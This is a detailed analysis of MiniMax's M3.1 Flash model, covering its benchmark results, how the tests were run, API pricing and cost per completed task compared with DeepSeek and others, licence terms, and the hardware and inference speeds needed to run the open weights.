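Models complete AutomationBench tasks through software tools, whereas OSWorld V2 tests whether a model can operate a computer across several applications. In such tests, the model receives a screenshot, outputs a click or text to type, and gets a new screenshot. The original OSWorld, from 2024, had 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checked the computer's state after each one.

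M3.1 Flash scored 61.7 on the new version, compared with 58.3 for Kimi K3 and 54.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With 369 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the 7.4-point lead over DeepSeek would be fairly convincing and the 3.4-point lead over Kimi K3 less so. The DeepSeek score may belong to the version DeepSeek released in September, because 爱范儿 calls the model "V4.1 Flash" here but "V4.1 Flash-1017" for AutomationBench and DeepSWE.

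Agents' Last Exam tests models on longer professional tasks with economic value, many of which involve operating a computer. MiniMax's chart covers 152 tasks, and the score is the share that a model passes. M3.1 Flash scored 29.6%, which is 45 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one or two more, and Opus 5.5 passed about 58.

This is the hardest agentic test with a known scoring rule in MiniMax's comparison, and even the best model on the chart failed about 62% of the tasks. Such a test can separate strong models better than one on which they all score above 70%. But with only 152 tasks, the standard error of M3.1 Flash's score is 3.7 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is far too small to matter. Opus 5.5's lead of about eight points probably reflects a real difference, although a single run would leave some doubt.

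### Cybersecurity, long contexts and exam questions

CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. M3.1 Flash scored 82.2, which MiniMax's post rounds to 82%.

LOCA-Bench measures how well a model does tasks with a long context, and "256K" appears to refer to a context of about 256,000 tokens. M3.1 Flash scored 60.3, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.0. This is the only score in the comparison that directly concerns long contexts, so it is relevant to MiniMax's decision to use sparse attention in every layer. It suggests that M3.1 Flash still works about as well as a leading model at 256K, which is twice the longest context in the June paper's quality tests. But 256K is a quarter of the advertised window, and MiniMax reports no benchmark result at a million tokens.

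Humanity's Last Exam is a more traditional test, with about 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many academic subjects. Each question is multiple-choice or has a short answer that a grader can check. "Without tools" means the model cannot search the web or run code, so it must rely on what it learned in training and on its reasoning. M3.1 Flash scored 43.4, slightly more than DeepSeek's model, according to 智东西.

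The larger American models do better on this exam. Together AI, a cloud provider that hosts open models, lists 53% for Opus 5 and 47% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test conditions may differ. Their lead would not be surprising, because a smaller model taking an exam without tools cannot make up for gaps in its knowledge by looking up facts or running programs to check its work, as an agent can. 智东西 concludes from the whole set of scores that M3.1 Flash is not lopsided, but this comparison suggests that it is stronger as an agent than in academic knowledge.

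### Who ran the tests, and with what settings

Riley (2026), in *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model*, attributes the OSWorld V2 and BankerToolBench scores to MiniMax's own testing and notes that nobody had independently checked MiniMax's or DeepSeek's DeepSWE results. The text of MiniMax's post does not identify who ran the tests.

MiniMax may not have run all its competitors' models itself. Its 77.0 for DeepSeek on DeepSWE matches the 77% that DeepSeek had announced two days earlier, and its scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol match the rounded figures on Together AI's site, 74% and 73%. MiniMax could have obtained the same results in its own tests, but it more likely took them from published sources. This is a reasonable practice, and it avoids the risk of a company running a competitor's model badly. However, the scores may then come from different harnesses. The choice of harness alone had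 changed M2.5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by 4.1 points, and the three models ranked just below DeepSeek on DeepSWE are within one point of each other.

MiniMax does not name the harness for any benchmark in the text of the launch post, though it described the conditions of some tests for M3. For Agents' Last Exam, 爱范儿 reports that each model was run with the harness and reasoning settings that produced its best result. This is a reasonable way to compare what the models can achieve, but a customer who uses M3.1 Flash in a different harness may get worse results.

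The effort settings are known for only some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Effort setting for M3.1 Flash | Scores at other settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | max | 72.1 at xhigh, 68.1 at high |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | not stated for 62.2; max gives 62.8 | 52.8 at low |
| Agents' Last Exam | the model's best configuration | – |
| All others | not stated | – |

M3.1 Flash reasons before every answer, and developers can adjust the amount of reasoning but can't turn it off. MiniMax's speed and benchmark claims may therefore describe different ways of using the model. The advertised output speed is for "everyday use", but the model writes more tokens at maximum effort. If it writes three times as many at the same speed, a task takes three times as long, excluding time spent running tools.

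Most press reports repeat MiniMax's figures, so the number of reports does not make the scores more reliable. For instance, 财经网's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026) follows the launch announcement closely and ends with a disclaimer that describes such content as company publicity.

### "On par with top models"

MiniMax makes this claim about AutomationBench, DeepSWE and Agents' Last Exam. On AutomationBench, M3.1 Flash scored well above Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and on DeepSWE it was level with them. On Agents' Last Exam it was level with GPT-5.6 Sol but about eight points behind Opus 5.5, the best model on MiniMax's own chart. The claim therefore holds for two of the three benchmarks, if "top models" means the ones MiniMax chose.

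Some of those models were not the strongest available in October 2026. The press accounts quote a score for Opus 5.5 only on Agents' Last Exam and otherwise use the older Opus 5. They quote no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, although GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were already available. 智东西 mentions a user who had compared Space Bunny with GPT-6 Sol, and its staff had informally judged Space Bunny to be close to GPT-6 Astra. If M3.1 Flash only equals GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests, it would probably have compared less favourably with the GPT-6 models.

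Adding a stronger model would not have changed every ranking, however. Together AI lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, against 73.2% for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, Opus 5 scores higher, with 74% against 70% for Fable 5. M3.1 Flash's 73.7% is also higher than Fable 5's score, but this does not show that it is the more capable model overall. Models of quite different strength score within a few points of each other on DeepSWE, so similar scores are poor evidence that models are equally capable in general. They are better evidence that M3.1 Flash can do many ordinary programming tasks about as well as much more expensive models.

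### "First among Chinese models"

MiniMax limits this claim to OSWorld V2 and Agents' Last Exam. The scores reported in the press support it on OSWorld V2, where Kimi K3 is second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is third, although it is unclear which DeepSeek version MiniMax used. On Agents' Last Exam, 凤凰网 reports that M3.1 Flash passed more tasks than the other Chinese flagship models, but gives no scores for those models. On both benchmarks, the claim can cover only the models for which MiniMax had results.

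DeepSeek's model leads on DeepSWE and GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym, so M3.1 Flash is not the top Chinese model on every benchmark in the comparison. M3.1 Flash also has the highest score of any Chinese model on AutomationBench, although MiniMax does not describe that result this way. Its lead over DeepSeek's model on that benchmark is too small to be reliable.

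## Prices and the cost of a finished task

In China, MiniMax charges 1 yuan per million input tokens for M3.1 Flash, 4 yuan for output and 0.1 yuan for cached input, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). Customers elsewhere pay $0.15, $0.60 and $0.015. The rates are the same at any context length, although each token takes more computation in a longer text.

MiniMax still charged these rates in November 2026, according to *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026), a guide from Puter, whose software gives apps access to many makers' models. Artificial Analysis lists an average price of $0.10 per million tokens, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. This is consistent with the launch rates, at which that mix costs $0.1005. Both listings predate M4's launch on 3 December, so the price page is worth checking again before budgeting.

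Individuals can also subscribe to M Plan, which has three tiers called Go, Explore and Build. All three include M3.1 Flash. Text, images and audio draw on the same allowance. MiniMax limits usage per five hours and per week, and unused allowance expires. A subscriber who reaches a limit can buy credits at the normal API rates. MiniMax recommends paying per token for software in production.

M Plan replaced Token Plan, which cost $20, $50 or $120 a month. According to *MiniMax launches M3* (van Weelie, 2026), the $20 tier came with about 1.7 billion tokens. At M3's API rates, with 90% of the input cached, that many tokens of agentic work would have cost about $160, so a subscriber who used the whole allowance paid about an eighth of the API price.

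### Prices from M2 to M3.1 Flash

Token prices are hard to compare when a model has separate prices for input, cached input and output, so the table below includes the cost of an example agentic task. The task uses 10 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens. An agent could reach those totals in 100 steps, with an average history of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output per step.

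| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2, M2.1 and M2.5 | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | $0.69 |
| M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $0.96 |
| M3, full price at launch | $0.60 | $0.12 | $2.40 | $1.92 |
| M3, discounted, up to 512K input tokens | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $0.96 |
| M3, discounted, over 512K input tokens | $0.60 | $0.12 | $2.40 | $1.92 |
| M3.1 Flash, any length | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.345 |

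All rates are per million tokens. The rates for M2 to M3 come from MiniMax's price page, *Pay as You Go*, as it stood before M3.1 Flash. The example leaves out the cost of writing to the cache, which MiniMax listed at $0.375 for the M2 models but did not list for the later ones.

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June at a full price of $0.60 and $2.40, with half off for the first week, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. On 8 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed $0.30 and $1.20 for requests of up to 512K tokens, and MiniMax later crossed out the full price on its page and labelled the discount "Permanent 50% off". Customers probably never paid the full price for ordinary requests, so $0.30 and $1.20 are the right rates to compare with M3.1 Flash.

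M3's price doubles for requests with more than 512K input tokens. An uncached request of 600,000 tokens costs $0.36 on M3 and $0.09 on M3.1 Flash. M3 also has a priority service at 1.5 times the standard rate, for customers who want faster and more reliable responses. Puter found no such option for M3.1 Flash.

Prices did not fall steadily across the series. M2.7's cached input cost twice as much as M2.5's, which raised the cost of the example task by 39%, and M3 kept the higher rate. M3.1 Flash charges exactly half of M2.5's rates for all three kinds of tokens, so the price cut is smaller relative to M2.5 than to M3. MiniMax closed M2.5 and M2.7 to new users on the day it launched M3.1 Flash and planned to switch them off on 18 November.

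### Does M3.1 Flash cost 70% less than M3?

MiniMax opens its launch post by claiming that M3.1 Flash reduces "usage costs by 70%", but later limits this claim to agentic tasks. Some press coverage left out that limit, including an article on 财经网 with a 70% price cut in its headline. In dollars, only the price of cached input fell that much, by 75%, while the prices of new input and output fell by 50%.

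The saving on a task therefore depends on how much of the M3 bill went to cached input:

saving = 50% + 25% × (cached input's share of the M3 bill)

On M3, the example task costs $0.30 for new input, $0.54 for cached input and $0.12 for output. Cached input makes up 56% of the $0.96 total, so the saving is 64%. For the saving to reach 70%, cached input would have to make up 80% of the bill.

| Workload | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Saving |
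|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot for a month, no caching | $33.00 | $16.50 | 50% |
| Artificial Analysis's average mix, per million tokens | $0.22 | $0.10 | 55% |
| Example task, 90% of input cached | $0.96 | $0.345 | 64% |
| Example task, 99% of input cached | $0.744 | $0.224 | 70% |
| Example task, if M3.1 Flash needs 17% fewer tokens | $0.96 | $0.286 | 70% |
| Example task, if every request exceeds 512K tokens | $1.92 | $0.345 | 82% |

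The chatbot is an example from Puter. It answers 50,000 messages a month, each with 1,000 input and 300 output tokens.

Long agentic tasks can come close to having 99% of their input cached. If an agent's history grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, the total input is 10.1 million tokens, only 200,000 of which are new. With perfect caching, 98% of the input is cached and the saving is 69%. Caching is less reliable in practice, because a provider may delete a stored history while the agent waits for a slow tool, or the harness may shorten the history so that it no longer matches the cache.

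The saving is slightly closer to MiniMax's claim in yuan. M3's rates in China are 2.1 yuan for new input, 0.42 for cached input and 8.4 for output. Caixin's article gives these as half of the long-context rates. M3.1 Flash is 52% cheaper for new input and output and 76% cheaper for cached input. The example task costs 6.72 yuan on M3 and 2.30 on M3.1 Flash, a saving of 66%. The saving reaches 70% when about 97% of the input is cached. MiniMax may have calculated its figure in yuan, but the launch post does not show the calculation.

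A customer could also save 70% with less caching if M3.1 Flash used fewer tokens than M3 for the same work. At 90% caching, it would have to use about 17% fewer tokens of every kind. The saving would also be 70% if a fifth of the example's tokens were in M3 requests longer than 512K.

Independent measurements are somewhat lower. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per task of $0.49 for M3.1 Flash on its Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests, which is 62% less than the $1.29 for M3. The mix of tokens was similar to the example's, with M3 processing 10.4 billion input tokens and generating 105 million output tokens, about 1% as many. Some of the tests consist of exam questions, for which caching saves little, so the saving on the agentic tests alone may be larger.

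MiniMax's 70% saving is therefore realistic for long agentic tasks with almost perfect caching. An ordinary agent is more likely to save 60% to 65%, and a chatbot that sends short, unrelated questions will save half.

### DeepSeek's cheaper cached input

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has the same off-peak prices as M3.1 Flash for new input (1 yuan) and output (4 yuan). Its cached input costs 0.02 yuan, a fifth of MiniMax's price. DeepSeek set these prices in September and doubles them at peak times, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). (DeepSeek abandoned the rerouting mentioned in that title before it took effect.) The 17 October update, V4.1 Flash-1017, costs the same, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). In dollars, the off-peak rates are $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input.

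Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. These hours cover most of the working day in Beijing, where they fall at 09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00. Most of the American working day is off-peak.

The result of the comparison depends on the time of day and on how much of the input is cached. These are the costs of the example task in yuan, with different amounts of caching:

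| Share of input cached | M3.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | V4.1 Flash-1017, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.40 | 10.40 | 20.80 |
| 50% | 5.90 | 5.50 | 11.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 99% | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

At 90% caching, DeepSeek costs 31% less than MiniMax during off-peak hours and 37% more during peak hours. The off-peak difference of 0.72 yuan comes entirely from the nine million cached tokens, which cost 0.90 yuan at MiniMax and 0.18 yuan at DeepSeek. Above about 98% caching, DeepSeek is cheaper even during peak hours.

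智东西 says that M3.1 Flash's input and output cost about half as much as DeepSeek's at peak and the same off-peak. This is correct but leaves out cached input, which agents use most.

A company whose agents run around the clock would do about 21% of its work in peak hours. The example task would then cost an average of 1.91 yuan at DeepSeek, still less than at MiniMax. DeepSeek stays cheaper until about 46% of the work falls in peak hours. If both models need the same number of tokens, M3.1 Flash is cheaper for a Chinese company that runs its agents mainly in office hours, and DeepSeek's model is cheaper for nearly everyone else.

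The two models may use different numbers of tokens to finish the same task, because their tokenizers differ and one may take more steps. DeepSeek says the October update produces shorter outputs than the September version, which would lower its costs further.

A provider has to keep the KV cache between requests, and its size probably explains much of the difference in the price of cached input. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek's model needs 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a history of a million tokens. M3.1 Flash needs about 39 times as much. MiniMax would find it hard to match DeepSeek's price without redesigning its attention.

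DeepSeek had raised its prices shortly before this. V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens until mid-August. The price then rose to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). V4.1 Flash is slightly cheaper, but M3.1 Flash's $0.60 is still more than twice what DeepSeek charged in early August.

At least one large American company charges less per token than MiniMax, which lists its prices under the words "Most Cost-Effective". OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has cost $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cached input since 22 September, according to Yotta Labs. At those rates the example task costs $0.24, 30% less than on M3.1 Flash and about the same as on DeepSeek's model off-peak. These prices don't show whether Luna can do the same tasks.

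### What a completed task costs

A customer pays for failed attempts too. If someone repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs $1.00 per completed task. A model that costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $0.80 per completed task.

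MiniMax's launch post included charts of cost and score for three benchmarks. M3.1 Flash's result on Agents' Last Exam cost 739 yuan, according to 智东西. The outlet does not specify what this covers, but it is almost certainly the whole test. If it were the cost of one task, the model would have had to write up to 185 million tokens or read billions of cached ones.

The 739 yuan total works out to 4.86 yuan per attempt across the 152 tasks in MiniMax's chart, about twice the cost of the example task. The model passed 45 tasks, so the cost per pass was 16.4 yuan, or about $2.50 at the exchange rate implied by MiniMax's prices. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 58 tasks, so it would match that cost per pass if its full run cost about 950 yuan.

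The formula makes cheap models look better than they are because it treats attempts at the same task as independent. A task that is too hard for a model may stay too hard however often the model tries. On Agents' Last Exam, a customer could rerun the 107 failed tasks for about 520 yuan and still get few additional passes. A stronger model may be worth a much higher price for such tasks.

The formula also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. A benchmark does this with a program or an answer key, but a company often needs a person. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends five minutes on each result, checking costs $2.50 per attempt, while the model costs about $0.73. At a 30% success rate, the employee checks more than three results for each good one. In this example, a higher success rate saves far more than a lower token price. The promotional text that 财经网 published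 at the launch makes a similar point, that competition between models is now about reducing retries, rework and human intervention.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, M3.1 Flash scored higher than M3 and cost less per task. The cost of a successful result therefore probably fell by more than 62%.

### Why a low price per token can mislead

The number of tokens a model needs can matter as much as their price. M2 was an early example. Artificial Analysis (2025) found its price very competitive, but it used 120 million tokens to complete the firm's tests, as many as any other model at the time. A model priced twice as high per token would have cost less if it had used fewer than 60 million.

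In agentic work, the customer also pays for long outputs more than once, because they become part of the history sent at every later step. With M3.1 Flash, a million output tokens cost $0.60 to generate and $0.015 to resend from the cache, so after 40 more steps, resending them has cost as much as generating them.

Suppose the model in the example task writes 2,000 tokens at each of its 100 steps instead of 1,000, and the software keeps all of them in the history. The additional 100,000 output tokens cost $0.06. Resending them at every later step adds 4.95 million cached tokens, which cost another $0.074. The bill rises by 39%, from $0.345 to $0.479.

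Developers may be able to reduce the cost of a finished task by changing the reasoning setting. According to Puter, M3.1 Flash defaults to the highest setting, "max". In MiniMax's tests on AutomationBench, the model's score at "low" was 84% of its score at "max", so a completed task costs less at "low" if each attempt costs over 16% less. The saving per attempt depends on the task, and a developer can measure it by running a few dozen typical tasks at each setting.

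### Prices at other hosts

Because the weights are open, other companies can also sell access to M3.1 Flash. On 23 October, the day MiniMax released the weights, ModelIndex.ai's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five providers.

| Provider | Input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.55 | $0.245 |
| MiniMax | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.345 |
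| Parasail | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.345 |
| Together AI | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.345 |
| Wafer | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.345 |

InferenceNet was 29% cheaper than MiniMax on the example task. InferenceNet had raised its output price from $0.50 to $0.55 that same day, so these early prices may not have lasted. Three of the four outside providers matched MiniMax's price, which suggests that they had little room to go lower. Providers had more room with M3, which ModelIndex.ai listed from $0.23 for input and $0.96 for output, 20% or more below MiniMax's own rates.

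A host with lower prices may not be cheaper if it often loses the stored history, because customers then pay the full input rate for those tokens. If only 80% of the example's input were cached at InferenceNet, the task would cost $0.335, and nearly all of the saving over MiniMax would disappear.

Citi, Jefferies and Morgan Stanley responded favourably to M3.1 Flash, and Morgan Stanley kept its HK$900 price target for MiniMax's shares, according to 金融界's *MiniMax开源M3.1Flash模型，使用成本较上代降70%* (2026), an AI-generated market report. Caixin reported on 20 October that the shares rose briefly after the launch, then fell during trading to HK$168.3, their lowest price since the company's listing.

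## The release of the weights on 23 October 2026 and what it takes to run them

MiniMax published the weights on Hugging Face four days after the launch, as MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. According to TechNode, the release includes instructions for running the model with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models. TechNode doesn't mention training code, training data or a base model, which is the version before training to follow instructions.

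Outsiders can train the model further. vLLM supports reinforcement learning on the released 4-bit files with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged.

M3 came in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, according to NVIDIA. In M3.1 Flash, the 4-bit routed experts take up about 232 GB of the 250.1 GB, assuming the same layout as in M3. Most of the other weights are in MXFP8, an 8-bit format.

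Software support was available on the first day but unfinished. The vLLM team offered prebuilt packages and expected to merge the code into its nightly builds in about a week. Users of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, had to compile a version that its developers had not yet merged.

### What the licence allows

Unsloth lists the licence for its copy of M3.1 Flash as "minimax-community", the name of M3's licence. The terms below come from the M3 licence on Hugging Face. The M3.1 Flash licence may differ in details, so a company should read it before building a product.

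Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model for non-commercial purposes if they keep the copyright notice. Commercial users must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M3". They must also send MiniMax a one-time notice or, if the products and services that use the model earn more than $20 million a year, get written permission first. Because the threshold excludes a company's other revenue, a bank that uses the model only for internal work might need to send only a notice, but the license does not address that case.

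The definition of commercial use covers selling access to the model, selling products that rely on it, and deploying a fine-tuned version for profit. It also covers commercial use of an API, so a company that uses the model through a cloud provider's API may have to display the attribution too.

An appendix bans several uses for everyone, including support for "any military purpose", harm to minors, and false information intended to cause harm. The military ban makes no exception for defensive work.

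The commercial conditions and the bans on certain uses each mean that the weights are not "open source", the term used in the headline *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线三天处理超100万亿Token，今日正式开源* (刘, 2026).

FlagOS, a Chinese project that adapts models to different chips, labels its build of M3 for Hygon chips as Apache 2.0, a licence without MiniMax's restrictions. A company that relies on that label could break MiniMax's terms, unless FlagOS has a separate agreement with MiniMax.

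### How many chips the model needs

The model's parameters would take up 856 GB at 16 bits each, 428 GB at 8 bits and 214 GB at 4 bits. The released files are larger than 214 GB because they also contain scale factors and 8-bit weights. Converting the files to 16 bits would more than triple their size without restoring any accuracy lost in rounding.

NVIDIA's B200 chip has 180 GB of memory and AMD's MI355X has 288 GB, according to the AI company Zyphra. NVIDIA's B300 also has 288 GB. If 10% of the memory is reserved for temporary data, the released files fit on one B300 or two B200s. A 16-bit copy would need four B300s or six B200s. For M3 at 16 bits, vLLM recommends eight of NVIDIA's older H200 chips and describes the fit as tight.

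The remaining memory holds the KV cache. Including the index keys, each token of context takes up about 38,900 bytes, which gives these estimates:

| Chips | Memory left for the cache | Tokens of context, all users together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × B300 | 9 GB | 230,000 |
| 2 × B200 | 74 GB | 1.9 million |
| 2 × B300 | 268 GB | 6.9 million |
| 4 × B300 | 787 GB | 20.2 million |

The last row is close to vLLM's figure for four B300s, which is 76 conversations of 256K tokens, or 19.9 million tokens in total. One B300 is enough for experiments, though the draft model would use some of the 9 GB. Two B200s are the smallest setup in the table that can hold a conversation of a million tokens.

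vLLM's example commands use four chips. This number suits the model, because attention has four key-value heads and each chip can handle one. On AMD chips, the command runs the experts in an 8-bit format. If vLLM also stores them that way, the weights take up about 440 GB, which still leaves plenty of room on four MI355Xs.

### Running a compressed version on one computer

Unsloth makes smaller versions for people without data-centre chips. Unsloth measured how often each version's most likely next token matches that of the reference model:

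| Version | Download | Memory needed | Match, general chat | Match, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 134 GB | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 150–160 GB | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| 3-bit (largest) | 194.0 GB | 208 GB | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 256 GB | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 8-bit | 259.1 GB | 272 GB | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The memory figures allow for only 16K tokens of text. The 8-bit version is barely larger than the 4-bit one because it keeps the experts in MiniMax's 4-bit format.

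Unsloth describes the 8-bit version as a lossless conversion, yet it matches the reference only 97.8% of the time in general chat. The 2.2% mismatch probably comes from small differences in how the two programs do the arithmetic, so 97.8% rather than 100% is the right baseline for the other versions. The 4-bit version matches half a percentage point less often than that baseline, and the 2-bit version about nine points less often.

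Speed is another limit. The 2-bit version reads roughly 8 to 10 GB of weights for each token, so a desktop computer with 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth could produce at most 10 to 12 tokens per second. A long chain of reasoning would take many minutes. Computers with faster memory, such as those whose processor and graphics chip share it, would be faster.

### Why total throughput and speed per user trade off

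A server that handles more users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. With 16 users, each decode step reads more routed experts and 16 separate caches, but it reads the other weights only once for all users. The step therefore takes longer than it would for one user, but less than 16 times as long.

The following estimate is for four B300s, each reading 8 TB per second. It assumes M3's 128 routed experts per layer with four used per token, a context of 100,000 tokens for each user, and no draft model.

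| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, per user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 GB | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 16 | 111 GB | 290 | 4,600 |
| 76 | 260 GB | 120 | 9,400 |

With 76 users instead of one, each user's speed falls by a factor of 14 and the total rises by a factor of 5.5. These are upper limits because they leave out arithmetic and the time the chips spend exchanging results, which matters most when there are few users.

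SemiAnalysis has measured this trade-off. Its *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* charts public runs of the new model at 4-bit precision, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but its written comparisons cover M3. In those comparisons, M3 on NVIDIA's GB300 processed 35,258 tokens per second per chip when each user received 149 tokens per second, and 24,779 when each user received 199. Making each user's output a third faster reduced throughput by 30%. At 149 tokens per second per user, AMD's MI355X processed 21,452 tokens per second per chip, but the cost per token was only slightly higher than on the GB300.

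### Measured speeds for M3.1 Flash

vLLM published these results on the day of the release. Each is the best value the project reached for that measure:

- **NVIDIA GB300:** 418.9 tokens per second for each user
- **NVIDIA Rubin:** 724.9 tokens per second for each user, and 191,500 total tokens per second per chip
- **AMD MI355X:** 133.3 million total tokens per dollar

A chip cannot reach both Rubin results at once, because they come from opposite ends of the trade-off. MiniMax's own service runs at a median of over 170 tokens per second, much slower than vLLM's fastest setups, as expected of a provider that also has to keep costs down.

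"Total tokens" includes input, most of which comes from the cache. vLLM used AgentX, a benchmark introduced in August (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). It imitates long programming sessions in which more than 95% of the input is cached. A Rubin chip that handles 191,500 tokens per second therefore computes perhaps 10,000 or fewer of them and already has the keys and values for the rest.

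This makes AgentX results hard to compare with tests that use fresh input. In SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300*, M3 reached 11,209 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second for each user, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. That is less than a third of the GB300 result above, even though each user received fewer tokens per second. The two chips are closely related, so most of the difference probably comes from caching.

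The AMD result works out to $0.0075 per million tokens, based on the total cost of buying and running the hardware. At MiniMax's API rates, a million tokens would cost about $0.024 if 97% were cached input, 2% new input and 1% output. A provider could profit at that price only if it kept its chips about as busy as they were in the test.

vLLM also reports how much individual changes to its software helped. To speed up the indexer's scan, vLLM divides the context among the chips so that each scans only a part. On four GB300s with 512K tokens of context, this made the indexer up to 3.3 times as fast, close to the ideal of four. A new instruction for NVIDIA chips, which converts 4-bit numbers to 8-bit ones inside the attention program, sped up the indexer's comparisons by up to 1.7 times and attention on the selected blocks by up to 1.3 times.

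For prefill, vLLM combined several small operations into one, which reduced the median wait for the first token by about 19% on four chips. Each of these gains applies only to part of the calculation or under particular conditions, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the overall speedup.

### How the draft model speeds up decoding

Speculative decoding with the DSpark draft model saves time because the large model reads most of its weights once per group of proposed tokens instead of once per token.

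In vLLM's commands, the draft model picks its proposals at random according to its own probabilities. The standard method for checking such proposals keeps the large model's distribution intact. If the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the program accepts the token with probability

min(1, *p* / *q*)

If the program rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did, in proportion to *p* − *q*. Suppose the next word in a piece of code is either "if" or "for". The draft model gives them 60% and 40%, while the large model gives each 50%. The draft model proposes "if" 60% of the time, and the program accepts five-sixths of those proposals, so "if" appears 50% of the time. The program replaces the rejected 10% with "for", which raises that word from 40% to 50%.

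The chance of accepting a proposal is the overlap between the two distributions:

*a* = Σ min(*p*, *q*)

In this example it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A draft model that predicts badly slows generation but does not make the output worse.

Longer drafts also waste more work. With seven proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, the large model computes eight positions to produce an average of 4.2 tokens, so it does about 1.9 times as much arithmetic per token as it would without drafting. A chip serving few users has spare capacity for this, but a very busy one may not. vLLM's command for AMD chips uses three proposals instead of seven. In its guide to M3, vLLM called three a conservative starting point and advised operators to tune the number.

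The draft model also takes time to run. vLLM made the draft model's attention 1.3 to 2 times as fast, which cut the total time per pass by 5%. This implies that attention alone took roughly 10% to 22% of the pass before the change.

AgentX may not predict the benefit for real programming work. Its public recordings keep the lengths and timing of requests but leave out the prompts, code and tool results to protect users' privacy, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. A test based on them therefore has to use substitute text or assume an acceptance rate. To know the speedup on their own code, operators need to measure it.

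### The 100 trillion tokens of the first 72 hours

On the day it released the weights, MiniMax announced that M3.1 Flash had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours. 杨 reports that the tokens came from real users. That averages about 33 trillion tokens a day, over four times the daily average during the free Space Bunny trial.

The number is plausible. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for M3 on GB300 chips, with each user getting 149 tokens per second, it would take about 11,000 chips. At vLLM's best rate for M3.1 Flash on Rubin, it would take about 2,000.

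If customers had paid API rates for everything, 100 trillion tokens would have brought in about $2.4 million if 97% of input tokens were cached, or $10 million at the 70% that Artificial Analysis assumes. M Plan subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the actual amount may have been lower.

### Support on Chinese chips and in the cloud

凤凰网科技 reports that ten chip makers supported the model on the day of the release. Eight are Chinese: Huawei (Ascend), Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. The other two are NVIDIA and AMD. But 杨 describes the same announcement as a plan to work with these companies on first-day support, and 刘 writes that MiniMax "will" do so.

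None of the three reports gives a speed, accuracy score or chip model for the Chinese companies, while vLLM published measurements for both NVIDIA and AMD. The NVIDIA results are also a poor guide to performance on other hardware, because NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own format. A chip that cannot multiply in NVFP4 has to convert the weights first, which takes time and may use more memory.

There is better evidence that M3 runs on some Chinese chips. FlagOS published versions of it for Hygon's chips and T-Head's Zhenwu chip. M3.1 Flash has nearly the same architecture, so adapting it to these chips should be easier than starting from scratch. Public interest in these versions seems small. The Hygon version's page showed 13 downloads in a month, although Chinese companies may get the files elsewhere.

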